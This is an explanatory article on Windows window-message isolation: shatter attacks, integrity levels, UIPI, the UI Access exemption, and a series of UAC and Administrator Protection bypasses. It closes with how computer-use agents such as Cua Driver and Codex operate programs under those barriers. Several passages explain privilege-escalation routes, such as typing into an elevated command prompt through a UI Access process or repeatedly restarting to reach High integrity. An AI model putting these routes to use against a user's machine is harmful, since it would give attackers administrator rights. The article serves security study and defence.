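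Microsoft's own practice contradicted its view that programs on one desktop are peers. In October 2004 it patched a flaw in the functions that manage windows and rated it Important on Windows NT 4.0, 2000, XP and Server 2003. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, described the problem as one program changing the properties of another that ran with higher privileges. It added that a program should typically be able to do this only to programs with the same privileges, a rule that would make no sense if all programs on a desktop were peers. In *SetWindowLong Shatter Attacks* (2004), the researcher Brett Moore pointed out that attacks on the Windows interface are not limited to sending messages, so a developer who vetted every message would still not have been safe.

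Developers deserve some of the blame, but less than Howie or Lavery gave them. Microsoft had warned them for years, and the makers of products such as VirusScan ignored the warning. But in Windows NT 3.1, a service could access the user's desktop only if it ran as LocalSystem, a highly privileged account, according to Microsoft's early support article *Accessing the Application Desktop from a Service*. Microsoft warned against the practice in the same article but gave developers no alternative. On Microsoft's site, Osterman harshly criticized interactive services, mainly because they made shatter attacks possible.

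Paget was right that fixing WM_TIMER would not end the attacks, and the two bulletins of 2003 are strong evidence for that. The claim that Microsoft could not fix the underlying problem was too strong. The job restriction already blocked most messages between programs without breaking many applications, although someone had to apply it. Hexacorn's *Beating the dead horse, only to inject it some more* (2024) reports that shatter attacks are still available in many forms, but its examples show no gain in privileges.

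The idea that a privileged program can protect itself by vetting every request has held up worst. Microsoft's own programmers failed to vet requests properly in Utility Manager, faulty code in standard controls could defeat the vetting, and vetting cannot tell a forged click from a real one. In Vista, Microsoft stopped relying on this approach and had Windows compare the two programs' trust ranks before delivering a message.

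## What do integrity levels and User Interface Privilege Isolation block?

Integrity levels are the trust ranks that Windows compares, and every process has had one since Vista. Microsoft needed them partly because User Account Control (UAC), also new in Vista, put programs with different rights side by side whenever an administrator logged on.

### One user, two sets of rights

According to Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?*, most applications before Vista ran with an administrator's full rights. A shatter attack between two of these applications gained no additional rights, because both already had the same ones. Under UAC, an administrator's everyday programs run with ordinary rights, so malicious software running with those rights would gain more by taking over one of the few programs that still have full rights.

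Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* explains that when a member of the Administrators group logs on, Windows creates two linked access tokens, an ordinary one and a full one. The desktop and almost everything the user starts run with the ordinary token, which has Medium integrity. Windows uses the full token, which has High integrity, only for an elevated program, such as an installer, after the user has approved it.

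The ordinary token still lists the Administrators group, but Windows counts this entry only when a permission list denies administrators access. Windows also removes most of an administrator's privileges from the token. Conover's *Analysis of the Windows Vista Security Model*, a Symantec study of two pre-release builds from 2006, lists 5 privileges for an ordinary process and 23 for an elevated one. One of the missing privileges is the right to debug other programs, which lets its holder take control of any process.

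However, both tokens carry the same user identity. Windows permission lists grant access to users and groups, so a list that gives Alice full control of something gives it to both her elevated installer and a game she has just downloaded. Windows needed a way to distinguish between programs that run as Alice.

UAC also put programs with unequal rights on the same desktop, which Microsoft had spent years telling developers to avoid. Conover points out that Microsoft had advised running restricted applications on a separate desktop, so that they could not send messages to unrestricted ones. In Vista, Microsoft kept the shared desktop and added a barrier within it.

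### How Windows ranks programs and objects

An integrity level is a number. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* gives the values in hexadecimal, where 0x1000 is 4,096:

| Level | Value | Who gets it in Vista |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted | 0x0000 | anonymous logons |
| Low | 0x1000 | a few programs designed for minimal rights, such as Internet Explorer in Protected Mode |
| Medium | 0x2000 | most programs that a user runs |
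| High | 0x3000 | elevated programs |
| System | 0x4000 | services under LocalSystem and two other built-in service accounts |

Microsoft left gaps between the values so that it could add levels later, or give a process a level slightly above Medium. The token stores the level as if it were a group the user belongs to. For a Medium process, the entry is S-1-16-8192, where 16 marks an integrity label and 8192 is the decimal form of 0x2000.

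A new process normally gets its parent's level, but if the program's file has a lower label, the process gets the file's level. Microsoft's example is a calculator, lowcalc.exe, whose file has a Low label. When a user starts it from a Medium command prompt, it runs at Low.

Objects such as files and processes have levels too. Windows stores an object's level in a mandatory label, an entry in the object's security record that also lists what less trusted programs may not do to the object. Microsoft kept the label separate from the ordinary permission list, which an object's owner can edit, so that the label would stay in place when programs rewrote permissions. Most files have no label, and Windows treats them as Medium.

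When a program tries to open an object, Windows performs the check in this order:

1. It reads the integrity level in the program's token.
2. It reads the level in the object's label, or assumes Medium if there is no label.
3. If the object's level is higher, Windows rules out the kinds of access that the label forbids. By default this is writing, and Microsoft calls the rule "no-write-up".
4. It compares what the program has requested with the object's permission list, as earlier versions of Windows did.

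Suppose a website takes control of Alice's browser, which runs at Low, and tries to change a letter in her documents folder. Windows refuses at step 3 because the letter counts as Medium, even though the browser runs as Alice and the permission list gives her full control. Windows does let the browser read the letter. A Low program can also connect to network services as the user, so it may be able to send the letter elsewhere.

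Windows is stricter about access to processes. A process's label stops lower-integrity processes from reading from it as well as writing to it, because its memory may contain passwords or encryption keys. The integrity check still lets a lower process wait for a higher one to finish, get limited information about it and terminate it, though the permission list may forbid any of these.

The barrier depends on Windows using the right level for each request. Conover found that in the February 2006 build, a Low program could connect to its own machine through file sharing, as if over a network. Windows handled the request at Medium, so the program could put a malicious file in the user's Startup folder, where it would run at the next logon. Microsoft had closed this route by the public Beta 2.

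Administrators cannot turn off integrity checks through security policy, even by disabling UAC. But with UAC disabled, all of an administrator's programs run at High integrity, so the checks do little to isolate them from one another.

### The rule that Microsoft left out

Integrity levels resemble a model that the computer scientist Kenneth Biba published in 1977. In both, a less trusted program cannot modify a more trusted object. Biba's strict model also stops a more trusted program from reading less trusted data, because the data can corrupt the program. For example, a malformed document can exploit a programming error in the application that opens it.

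Microsoft acknowledges in its documents that many attacks work this way and that Windows does not enforce Biba's "no-read-down" rule. It gives no single reason for this, but it mainly wanted to prevent tampering, and it worried that strict limits on sharing between one user's applications would break programs and spoil conveniences such as copy and paste. The design assumes that a program handling untrusted data either runs at a low integrity level or verifies the data before using it, but Windows enforces neither.

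Microsoft also rejected a less strict version, the low-water-mark rule, under which a program may read less trusted data but drops to the level of that data. A High program may already have many important files open when it reads a Low one. If Windows closed those files, the program could malfunction. If Windows left them open, other Low programs might take control of the demoted program and use its access to the files.

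As a result, a High program often takes instructions from data that a Medium program can change. Windows keeps each user's settings in a part of the registry, its settings database, that both ordinary and elevated programs run by that user can write to. Microsoft again leaves the checking to developers, advising them to keep elevated programs' settings elsewhere and to check any file that an ordinary program could have changed.

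Conover used this weakness to bring back a shatter attack in the February 2006 build. When an ordinary program tried to change machine-wide settings without permission, Windows redirected the change to a private copy for that user, so that older software would keep working. One of these settings lists libraries for Windows to load into programs, and Conover wrote the name of a malicious library into the private copy of it. At the next logon, a High process called uxss.exe, which managed the desktop, read the copy and loaded the library. From inside uxss.exe, the attacker could load code into LocalSystem processes on the user's desktop.

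The malicious program changed a setting that a more trusted program then read, so it did not have to send a message to a higher-integrity window. By Beta 2, Microsoft had removed uxss.exe, the only process Conover had found vulnerable to this attack.

### What UIPI stops

The check on files and processes could not protect windows, because windows are not securable objects and have no label. Microsoft therefore built a second check, UIPI, into the window manager. When a process first uses the graphical interface, the window manager reads the integrity level from the process's token and applies it to every window the process creates. UIPI keeps using that level even if one of the process's threads later lowers its own.

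UIPI blocks most messages that a program sends to one with a higher integrity level. Messages to programs at the same or a lower level pass as they did before Vista. An ordinary program can therefore no longer change the length limit of a text box in an elevated program, send that program a WM_TIMER message or press its "Disable" button. Microsoft's *Event 1042* identifies shatter attacks as the threat and gives the example of a website, open in Internet Explorer, that tries to send messages to the elevated Microsoft Management Console.

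The barrier doesn't depend on the privileged program's developer knowing which messages are dangerous. Like the job restriction that Close and colleagues tested, it limits the sender, but nobody has to put the sender in a job first.

Messages were not the only route into another program. UIPI also blocks these:

- **Hooks.** A hook is a function that Windows calls when another program receives a message or some other event. To install one, Windows may load the hook's code library into every process on the desktop, which before Vista gave a program an easy way to run its code inside a more privileged one.
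- **Journal hooks.** These record or replay the input of all programs on the desktop.
- **Library injection.** A lower process cannot force a higher one to load its code library by other means either.
- **Synthetic input.** SendInput can insert keystrokes and clicks only into applications of equal or lower level, as Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* states.

The SendInput rule covers a case that a check on messages would miss. The caller names no target window, and according to Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010), the function has no information about where the input will end up, so the rule has to apply to whichever application would receive it. Without the rule, a Medium-integrity program could wait until an elevated command prompt had focus and then type a command.

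UI Access is a flag that exempts accessibility software from most of these restrictions. Microsoft lists reading the keyboard at all integrity levels among the extra powers it gives a program, so an ordinary Medium-integrity program should not be able to record what a user types into an elevated window.

These rules broke some legitimate software. In April 2006 Microsoft advised developers to test utilities that move other programs' windows, add buttons to them or type keystrokes for the user. At the time, SendKeys, a common way for Visual Basic programs to type into other applications, relied on journal hooks and failed unless the program ran at the highest level.

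### Which messages get through, and what the sender learns

Microsoft's documents differ on which messages UIPI blocks. The Vista design document says that a lower-integrity program can generally send messages that read data, such as WM_GETTEXT, which retrieves a window's text, but not messages that write it, such as WM_SETTEXT, which replaces that text. Microsoft's *Using the UIPIEnableStandardMsgs Fix*, written for Vista and Windows 7, instead says that Windows' standard messages, which are numbered below WM_USER (0x0400), can pass.

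The second account can't be right if it means all such messages. UIPI would then let through WM_SETTEXT (0x000C), as well as WM_TIMER (0x0113), which Paget used to attack VirusScan, and EM_SETWORDBREAKPROC (0x00D0), which Lavery used to attack patched systems.

Microsoft's *ChangeWindowMessageFilter function (winuser.h)* is more precise, stating that UIPI blocks all messages above WM_USER by default, while "certain" messages below it always pass. In February 2026 Google's security research team, Project Zero, likewise described a general block with a small set of permitted messages. The design document's distinction between reading and writing is a rough guide to which messages are permitted, but Microsoft gives no complete list. In 2006 the company explained that it sometimes let messages through when blocking them would break many programs and the security risk was low.

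Project Zero also writes that an ordinary screen reader cannot read the contents of an administrator program's windows. This can be consistent with the rule on WM_GETTEXT, because that message retrieves the text of one window at a time, while screen readers depend on richer interfaces such as UI Automation.

A separate disagreement concerns whether the sender finds out that UIPI has blocked its message. Here the documents describe different periods:

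| Period | What happens when UIPI blocks a message |
| --- | --- |
| April 2006, before Vista's release | SendMessage and other functions return success, for compatibility with existing programs |
| Vista | SendMessage and PostMessage return success, and Windows silently drops the message |
| Current documentation | Windows sets error code 5, "access denied" |

The Vista row comes from the design document and from Microsoft's *What is User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) on Vista*, which had its first reader comment in January 2007. The current behaviour is described in Microsoft's documentation of SendMessage and in its *PostMessageW function (winuser.h)*, which also states that PostMessage returns zero when it fails. Neither page gives a date for the change. Test logs at WineHQ, a project that reimplements Windows functions, show a message failing with error 5 on Windows 7, and one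 of the project's developers suggested that UIPI could be the cause. This is weak evidence that the change had happened by Windows 7.

To learn whether UIPI blocked a message, a program that uses SendMessage must check the error code, because the function's return value depends on the message. According to Microsoft's current documentation, neither the return value nor the error code for SendInput shows that UIPI caused a failure, so the program has to find another way to check whether its input arrived.

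### How a receiver opts in

Sometimes a privileged program has a good reason to accept messages from below. An elevated installer, for example, might want progress reports from an ordinary program. Its developer can permit a particular message with ChangeWindowMessageFilterEx, a function that Windows has had since Windows 7. The program passes it the handle of one of its windows, the message's identifier and one of three actions:

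- *Allow* lets the message reach that window from any lower program.
- *Disallow* blocks it, unless the program has allowed the message for all its windows or Windows allows it globally.
- *Reset* returns the window to the default.

The exception in *disallow* exists because Windows has two message filters, one for the whole process and one for each window. Vista had only the process-wide filter, set with ChangeWindowMessageFilter. Microsoft's *ChangeWindowMessageFilterEx function (winuser.h)* states that Windows delivers a message if either filter allows it. Microsoft now recommends ChangeWindowMessageFilterEx because the older function lets a message through to every window in the program. Neither function can block the standard messages that always pass, and programs at Low integrity or below can't use either.

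An administrator can also let chosen messages through the filter without changing the program's code. The UIPIEnableStandardMsgs fix adds those messages to the permitted list when the program loads. Microsoft prefers that the developer replace window messages with another way of communicating that can have its own security checks.

Unlike what Paget proposed in 2003, the filter selects messages by identifier and not by sender. An installer that accepts progress reports from one ordinary program therefore accepts the same message from every ordinary program. If a developer allows a message, the program's only defence is again to vet it.

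### What remains shared

Under UIPI, programs of all integrity levels still share the clipboard and the desktop window, which owns the surface of the screen. A lower-integrity program can also paint over a higher-integrity program's window, because the Windows drawing system doesn't control which program paints where. The lower program could make an elevated program appear to show false text, even though it can't press that program's buttons.

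A Medium program can probably also copy the pixels of a visible elevated window. The Vista design document does not mention screen capture, even in its list of what UIPI blocks, but it says that the screen surface remains shared. Microsoft also states that the integrity mechanism prevents disclosure only of information in a process's memory. This is an inference from Vista-era documents, not a test result. The inference does not cover the UAC approval prompt when Windows shows it on the Winlogon desktop, which ordinary programs cannot open.

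### Who can operate whom

This table shows whether one program can operate another's windows with messages or SendInput when both are on the same desktop, the sender has no UI Access and the receiver has not opened its message filter.

| Sender | Low receiver | Medium receiver | High receiver | System receiver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Low** | yes | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| **Medium** | yes | yes | blocked | blocked |
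| **High** | yes | yes | yes | blocked |
| **System** | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose Alice, an administrator, opens Registry Editor, the Windows tool for changing the registry, and approves the UAC prompt. Registry Editor runs at High. A malicious program she downloaded earlier runs at Medium, also as Alice, and tries to use Registry Editor to change a machine-wide setting.

The program first sends WM_SETTEXT to put its own value in one of Registry Editor's text boxes. UIPI blocks the message, and a current version of Windows reports error 5. The program then waits for Alice to click on Registry Editor before trying to type the value with SendInput, but the keystrokes do not arrive. It also can't install a hook in Registry Editor, and the no-write-up rule stops it from writing directly into the process's memory.

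The program can probably still take a screenshot that shows which setting Alice is viewing. It can also put a different value on the clipboard, which she might then paste. It can change Alice's personal settings without Registry Editor because they have Medium integrity, and some elevated program may later read them.

If Registry Editor ran at Medium instead, the malicious program could operate it freely but would gain little, since Registry Editor would have only the ordinary rights that the program already has. The same freedom matters more with other software. If Alice's email program runs at Medium, UIPI lets any other Medium program type a message into it and press "Send". Paget's objection that shatter attacks were not only about gaining privileges therefore still applies between programs at the same level.

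### Moving users out of the services' session

Services running as LocalSystem have System integrity level, so UIPI alone would stop a user's programs from sending them most messages. Moving users out of session 0 separated their programs from services completely. Project Zero describes the move as a further protection in case UIPI proved inadequate. Mandt, who studied the part of the Windows kernel that manages windows, also cites shatter attacks as a reason for it.

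To do this, Microsoft changed how Windows starts. Ionescu (2008), in *Inside Session 0 Isolation and the UI Detection Service*, explains that nobody can reach session 0 through a normal logon any more, so it no longer needs the logon program, winlogon.exe, and a simpler program, wininit.exe, replaces it there.

The separation broke services that relied on showing windows. If such a service opens a dialog in session 0 and waits for an answer, it waits forever, because the user never sees the dialog. According to Conover, this happens even if the developer has marked the service as interactive. A service that only needs to show the user a message can call WTSSendMessage, which displays it in the user's session.

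A service that needs a full interface must have a separate program in the user's session, as Lavery recommended in 2003. The service and that program communicate through channels such as remote procedure calls, which let one program call a function in another. Integrity levels do not restrict most of these channels, and Microsoft warns developers that services should carefully check any data they receive from Low-integrity programs.

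UAC itself works this way. The service that starts elevated programs runs in session 0 and cannot show the approval prompt, so it starts consent.exe in the user's session to display it. Consent.exe runs as LocalSystem, and Conover counted four other processes with LocalSystem's rights in session 1 of the early build, including winlogon.exe. Moving the services to session 0 left some powerful programs in the user's session, and these still depended on UIPI and separate desktops for protection.

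## Why are some programs exempt from the barrier, and how has the exemption held up?

UIPI also blocks software that some people need to use Windows at all. A screen reader tells a blind user what is on the screen and presses buttons for them. With ordinary rights it runs at Medium integrity, so when the user opens an elevated installer, UIPI stops the screen reader from reading the installer's windows or pressing "Next". Google Project Zero calls this an unacceptable compromise, and Vista needed a way to let such programs past the barrier.

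The user may also need help with the logon screen and the dialog that asks for administrator rights. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* explains that both run at a higher integrity level so that malicious software cannot simulate the user's input there. Because Windows can't distinguish a screen reader's clicks from a malicious program's, Microsoft exempted particular programs.

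### The flag and its three conditions

The exemption comes from a flag called UI Access in a process's access token. When a process with this flag first connects to the window manager, Windows lifts many of UIPI's restrictions for it. Setting the flag requires a privilege that ordinary users do not have, so a system service must set it. Microsoft gave the job to the UAC service, which already started elevated programs.

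The service checks three things about a program's file before it starts the program with the flag:

1. The file's manifest, a block of settings that the developer builds into it, must set uiAccess to true.
2. The file must carry a digital signature, made with a certificate that the computer trusts. The signature identifies the publisher and shows that nobody has altered the file since.
3. The file must be in a folder that only administrators can change, such as Program Files.

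If a program fails the signature or folder check, it does not get the flag. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control* page on secure locations, administrators can turn off the folder check but not the signature check.

None of the three conditions shows that a program helps people with disabilities. Microsoft tells developers to use UI Access only for assistive technology, and specifically not to use it to keep an ordinary program's window above others. But according to Google Project Zero, a program can be signed with any code-signing certificate the machine trusts, without a countersignature from Microsoft. The signature and the folder show that an identifiable publisher made the program and, if the folder check works, that an administrator allowed it onto the machine.

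The service does not ask the user for approval before starting such a program. If it did, a person who needs a screen reader to answer prompts could not answer the prompt that starts the screen reader. Without a prompt, the three conditions are the only protection. A second Microsoft *User Account Control* page, on elevation prompts, says that UI Access programs must be "highly trusted" because they have to be able to respond to those prompts.

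The same page describes a setting that weakens the protection further. An organisation can let UI Access programs move the approval prompt for standard users (non-administrators) from the protected Winlogon desktop to the user's own desktop, mainly so that a technician connected through Windows Remote Assistance can see it and type a password. Microsoft warns that a malicious program might then intercept the data, and leaves the setting off by default.

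### The integrity level that comes with the flag

The new process receives a copy of the caller's token with the flag turned on and, usually, a higher integrity level. Google Project Zero gives the rules:

| Who starts the program | Its integrity level |
| --- | --- |
| An administrator's ordinary program | High |
| An administrator's elevated program | High |
| A standard user's program | the caller's level plus 16, up to High |

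The increase protects the flag. If a screen reader stayed at Medium, any other Medium program run by the same user could write code into its memory and use its exemption. An extra 16 is enough to prevent this because Windows compares the exact numbers. But the increases can add up, so a program that has the service restart it about 255 times can climb from Medium to High. Google Project Zero describes this method as noisy but workable.

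High integrity does not give the process administrator rights. A screen reader that an administrator starts in the normal way still has the groups and privileges of the ordinary token. It cannot change machine-wide settings itself, but it can operate programs that can.

### What the flag permits

According to Microsoft, a process with UI Access can bring any window to the front, send input to any application with SendInput and read the keyboard at all integrity levels. It can also set journal hooks and attach its input processing to that of a higher-integrity program. Google Project Zero adds that such a process can send window messages to higher-integrity programs.

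Even with the UI Access flag, a process cannot install the kind of hook that loads its code into another program unless its integrity level equals or exceeds the target's. Google Project Zero found that the flag alone is not enough on current Windows, although Microsoft's documentation of one accessibility function says it is.

That function, GetProcessHandleFromHwnd, gives the caller a handle to the process that owns a window, which can be used to read and change the process's memory. Starting with a 2018 version of Windows 10, a caller with UI Access could get this handle for almost any process with a window on the same desktop, regardless of either process's integrity level. Microsoft fixed this flaw in 2023. Since version 24H2 of Windows 11, only programs with UI Access can use the function, and they still need a sufficient integrity level to get more access than an ordinary request would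 give them.

An attacker can do a great deal without loading code into the target. A UI Access process can bring an administrator's command prompt to the front, type a command and press Enter, and Windows will run the command with administrator rights. The command prompt provides both of Lavery's ingredients, a place for instructions and a trigger, so the attacker needs no memory addresses and no programming error. Other programs are less convenient targets because the attacker can use only the actions in their windows.

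Sources disagree about how far the exemption extends when a standard user starts the program. Microsoft says that such a program runs slightly above Medium and cannot access elevated windows. Google Project Zero says that it can send them messages but cannot install hooks in them. Project Zero is more likely to be right about messages and keystrokes, since every UI Access process can drive any application's window, according to Microsoft's own policy page. Microsoft's statement may refer to richer interfaces such as UI Automation, which screen readers need to describe a window properly.

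The flag hardly matters at High integrity, because a process there can already load code into any other High process on the desktop that has a window, even a hidden one. Some standard Windows components create hidden windows just to receive messages, so a program may have one without its developer intending it.

### Why ordinary UAC was not a security boundary

When an administrator starts a UI Access process, it therefore reaches High integrity silently and can take over elevated programs. Microsoft had to treat this as a security flaw only if it breached a security boundary, which is a separation that Microsoft commits to defend with security fixes, such as the one between two users' accounts. Soon after Vista's release, Microsoft classified UAC as a security feature instead, so it gave low priority to ways for a limited program to gain administrator rights without a prompt.

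Google Project Zero's *Windows Administrator Protection* traces this to UAC's design, in which an administrator's ordinary and elevated programs share one user's folders and settings. Under some conditions, a limited program could also borrow an elevated program's token. In Windows 7, Microsoft then reduced prompts by letting selected Microsoft programs elevate automatically. Attackers found ways to make those programs act on their behalf. Users could turn this feature off, but few changed the default.

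UACMe, a public collection of UAC bypasses, listed 81 techniques when Google Project Zero wrote about it in early 2026. Microsoft had blocked some of them in major updates without announcing it, but others still worked on the latest version of Windows 11. Malware regularly used known bypasses.

In 2017 James Forshaw, the Project Zero researcher who wrote these analyses, reported that an unusual kind of file name could make the UI Access folder check accept an unprotected location. Microsoft again issued no security bulletin, but eventually fixed the fault in a later version of Windows. It had responded similarly when Close and colleagues reported that messages could escape from a restricted job.

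### Administrator Protection

In 2024 Microsoft presented Administrator Protection, a replacement for the way UAC treats administrators. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* describes the feature as "a new security boundary with support to fix any reported security bugs".

Under this system, the user approves a program with Windows Hello, for example with a PIN or fingerprint. Windows then runs the program under a hidden account that it creates and manages, which security researchers call the shadow administrator. The account has its own folders and registry settings, and Windows discards its token when the program ends. Windows no longer elevates programs automatically, so every request for administrator rights should produce a prompt.

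UAC already had something similar for standard users, who must get an administrator to type a name and password. This was more secure because the two accounts had separate profiles, but it was practical mainly for technical support, since sharing an administrator's password is a risk. The shadow administrator avoids that risk because it has no password to share.

Forshaw had to work out for himself what would count as crossing the new boundary. He assumed an attacker would have to tamper with the shadow administrator's profile, take over a process running under its account, or start an administrator process without a prompt. A program does not breach the boundary if it persuades the user to approve a request, or if it makes the prompt name a harmless program while preparing to use that program's rights for something else. The boundary protects against silent elevation, and the user remains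 responsible for judging requests.

Microsoft included Administrator Protection in an optional update in October 2025, then disabled it on 1 December because of an application compatibility problem. Google Project Zero thought the problem was unlikely to be connected with the bypasses. The feature returned in August 2026. Microsoft's *The August 2026 Windows non-security preview update is now available* (2026) states that it is off by default and that administrators can enable it through Microsoft's management tools.

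IT-Administrator's *Administratorschutz in Windows 11 aktivieren* reports that Microsoft distributed Administrator Protection to all devices running versions 24H2 and 25H2 with its regular monthly updates. The feature is already enabled in the security baselines, the recommended settings that Microsoft publishes for organisations. Using the feature with those baselines caused errors in Group Policy, which organisations use to configure their machines, until an October update fixed them. Microsoft has confirmed that users without administrator rights may be unable to connect to a protected machine by Remote Desktop. ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft introduce finalmente Protezione amministratore in Windows 11* adds that the feature does not yet cover Microsoft's cloud-hosted desktops or Windows Server.

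### Nine ways around the new boundary

Microsoft had asked Forshaw to help find faults in Administrator Protection while it was still in test versions of Windows. He commented on a design document, noticed that it gave little consideration to UI Access, and then tested the software. He found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently, five of which came from the implementation of UI Access.

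Microsoft had carried the exemption over from UAC unchanged. A UI Access process still ran as the limited user, with that user's profile, but at High integrity and on the same desktop as the shadow administrator's programs. It could load code into one of those programs, despite the different account, as long as the program had a window and started without a prompt. Some of Windows' own scheduled maintenance tasks qualified. Any fault that let a limited program run its code inside a UI Access process could therefore breach the boundary.

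Such faults were common, and Google Project Zero groups them by cause. One cause was the shared profile. The On-Screen Keyboard, a Microsoft accessibility program, loaded a code library from a location that depended on the user's own settings, so a limited program could choose the library by changing those settings. Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program, had a similar weakness, which another researcher, Sascha Mayer, had already published as a UAC bypass.

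Both programs had valid signatures and came from protected folders, so they met every condition for the flag. The conditions apply to the program's file, but these programs also took instructions from data that less trusted programs could change. Conover had exploited the same weakness in uxss.exe in 2006.

A second cause was the path check. Ordinary users can install signed app packages, which Windows puts in a subfolder of Program Files. The check counted that subfolder as protected, so a user could place a new UI Access program there without an administrator's approval. Microsoft has since excluded the subfolder. In another case, the UAC service confirmed a program's true location but then started it using the path the caller had supplied. The caller could change where that path led after the check but before the program loaded its libraries.

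The service also accepted launch options from the caller without filtering them, and one option gave the caller full control of the new process. Forshaw had publicly described this as a UAC bypass years earlier, and he writes that it had "clearly slipped through the cracks".

The remaining cause was the reuse of tokens. A limited program could once copy the token of a UI Access process, lower the copy's integrity level and use it to start another program, which kept the UI Access flag. Microsoft changed Windows to clear the flag when a program lowers a token's level, but Forshaw found other parts of the kernel, the core of the operating system, that lowered the level without clearing the flag. This route did not usually give the new program High integrity, so it could not use hooks, but it could send messages to more privileged windows.

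The other four bypasses did not involve UI Access. Some were old, publicly known UAC bypasses that still worked. In the most unusual one, a limited program could change what an administrator process found when it looked for the C: drive, making it load the wrong code. Forshaw had known about the underlying behaviour for years but could never use it against UAC. It became usable because Administrator Protection creates a new logon session, Windows' record of one authenticated logon, each time the user elevates a program. He attributes the bypass to five interacting Windows features, none of which is clearly a bug by itself, and does not blame Microsoft for missing it.

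### What Microsoft repaired

Microsoft fixed all nine, some before the October 2025 release and others later through security bulletins. At least one fix took more than one attempt. Google published one of Forshaw's reports on Administrator Protection after an inadequate fix, according to the title of Neowin's *Google exposes Windows 11 security flaw after Microsoft fails to patch it*. Google normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

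The most important repair came with Administrator Protection, under which Windows no longer runs UI Access processes as the limited user. It starts them with a filtered, reduced-rights copy of the shadow administrator's token, so they no longer use the limited user's settings and folders. This removes the cause of the On-Screen Keyboard and Quick Assist attacks from every UI Access program, not just those two.

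The redesign does not change what High integrity allows. Forshaw warns that code running in any High process, with or without the flag, can still defeat Administrator Protection. He expects Microsoft to treat any new way of getting code into a UI Access process as a vulnerability and fix it.

Evidence from later in 2026 suggests that Microsoft now gives Administrator Protection bypasses in general a public identifier and a security fix, which it did not do for ordinary UAC bypasses. STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026) records another flaw after the nine, CVE-2026-42829, which let a user with low privileges bypass the feature without anyone else's help. Microsoft rated it Important and issued an official fix, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it. The record attributes the flaw to improper access control and does not link it to UI Access.

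### Accessibility against isolation

Forshaw mainly criticizes Microsoft for not being bold enough. By making small changes to UAC, it inherited almost 20 years of bypasses that it had chosen not to fix. He argues that more rigorous testing would have caught many of them, and several were public before Administrator Protection existed, which supports his argument. In June 2025, SpecterOps' *Administrator Protection Review* (2025) had questioned why known vulnerabilities remained when Microsoft's own announcement mentioned bypasses.

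He would have preferred a system that grants a user a specific extra right for a specific task, as some Unix systems can. He suspects compatibility prevented this, because Windows programs do not expect such a radical change. Even so, he considers Administrator Protection an improvement over UAC, provided Microsoft eventually turns it on by default.

These problems do not justify abolishing the exemption. Without it, a blind administrator could not operate an elevated installer and would have strong reasons to turn off UAC, which would leave UIPI with little to separate.

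Stricter rules on which programs may have the flag would stop only some attacks. If Microsoft had required its own signature on every UI Access program, an attacker could not have installed a new one as an app package, but the attacks through the On-Screen Keyboard and Quick Assist would still have worked, because Microsoft made both.

Limiting the privileges that come with the flag looks more promising. A screen reader has to read windows and press buttons, but an administrator's screen reader also gets High integrity, which lets it load code into elevated programs. Microsoft could have given it only the small increase that a standard user's screen reader receives. That would still protect it from Medium programs while keeping its hooks out of High ones. An attacker who controlled the screen reader could still type into an administrator's command prompt, and if Microsoft's account is correct,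 the screen reader might lose access to elevated windows altogether. Microsoft would also have to stop programs from reaching High integrity by restarting.

The redesign may also cause problems for users of accessibility software. Microsoft warns that an application's settings do not carry over between the ordinary and elevated profiles. A screen reader that now runs under the shadow administrator's account might therefore not use the voice and reading speed its user chose, unless its developer stores those settings where both accounts can access them.

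Forshaw advises users never to run as an administrator, under any version of UAC. That is harder for people who depend on a screen reader. According to Microsoft, an assistive program can reach elevated windows only if a user with administrator privileges starts it, so a blind person who follows this advice by using a standard account may be unable to use those windows.

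## How do AI agents operate Windows programs, and where does the barrier stop them?

A computer-use agent needs much the same access to other programs as a screen reader does. It has to find out what a window contains, then press buttons and type there. But nothing in the agents' documentation indicates that they have a screen reader's exemption from UIPI, so the barrier should apply to them as it does to any ordinary program.

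### How four agents see and act

The most detailed public account concerns Cua Driver, an open-source program that carries out actions for a separate AI agent, such as Claude Code or Codex. Bonacci (2026), in *Inside Windows computer-use*, explains that no single method worked on every kind of Windows program. The driver therefore chooses a method for each action:

1. If the agent picks an element from the UI Automation tree, the driver calls that element's own action, such as pressing a button or setting a value.
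2. If the agent gives only a position in a picture of the window, the driver looks for an element there and calls its action.
3. If it finds no usable action, for example because the agent clicked on a drawing canvas, it posts window messages with PostMessage.
4. If the target is known to ignore posted messages, the driver stops and returns the error background_unavailable. The agent can then ask for the foreground for that one action, and the driver uses SendInput.

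The first three methods normally leave the user's pointer and active window alone, so the user can keep working while the agent does. The driver draws a separate cursor to show where the agent is acting. SendInput may have to bring the target window to the front, which interrupts the user. Bonacci's list of actions that need it includes clicks at a position in Chromium-based browsers, buttons in some Linux-style programs and certain drags.

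To capture an image of a window, the driver first tries PrintWindow, an old Windows function that returns a black image for many newer programs. It then tries a newer function that gets the image from the part of Windows that assembles the screen, which works even if another window covers the target. As a last resort, it copies the window's region of the screen and marks the result if something covered the target.

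An agent that starts from a service or a remote command line can end up in session 0, where it has no desktop to look at. Cua Driver solves this by running a background process in the user's session and sending it the agent's commands through an interprocess channel. Developers of interactive services had to split their programs the same way after Vista.

Bonacci mentions neither UIPI nor integrity levels. But Cua, the project behind the driver, says that installing it requires no administrator access and that it normally starts when the user signs in, so the driver should run at Medium integrity. UI Access requires, among other things, that a program be in a protected folder such as Program Files, and an installer without administrator rights can't put the driver there.

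OpenAI added computer use on Windows to its coding agent Codex on 29 May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, Codex operates desktop programs by seeing, clicking and typing in the foreground. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use* (2026) adds that Codex moves the user's pointer and can't work in the background while the user continues in the same Windows session. A program that relies on SendInput would behave this way, although OpenAI does not name the function. According to *Windows*, OpenAI's page about the Codex app, the agent inherits the app's permission level when a user starts the app as administrator. If the user starts it normally, the agent should run at Medium. OpenAI describes this inheritance for commands and gives no separate level for computer use.

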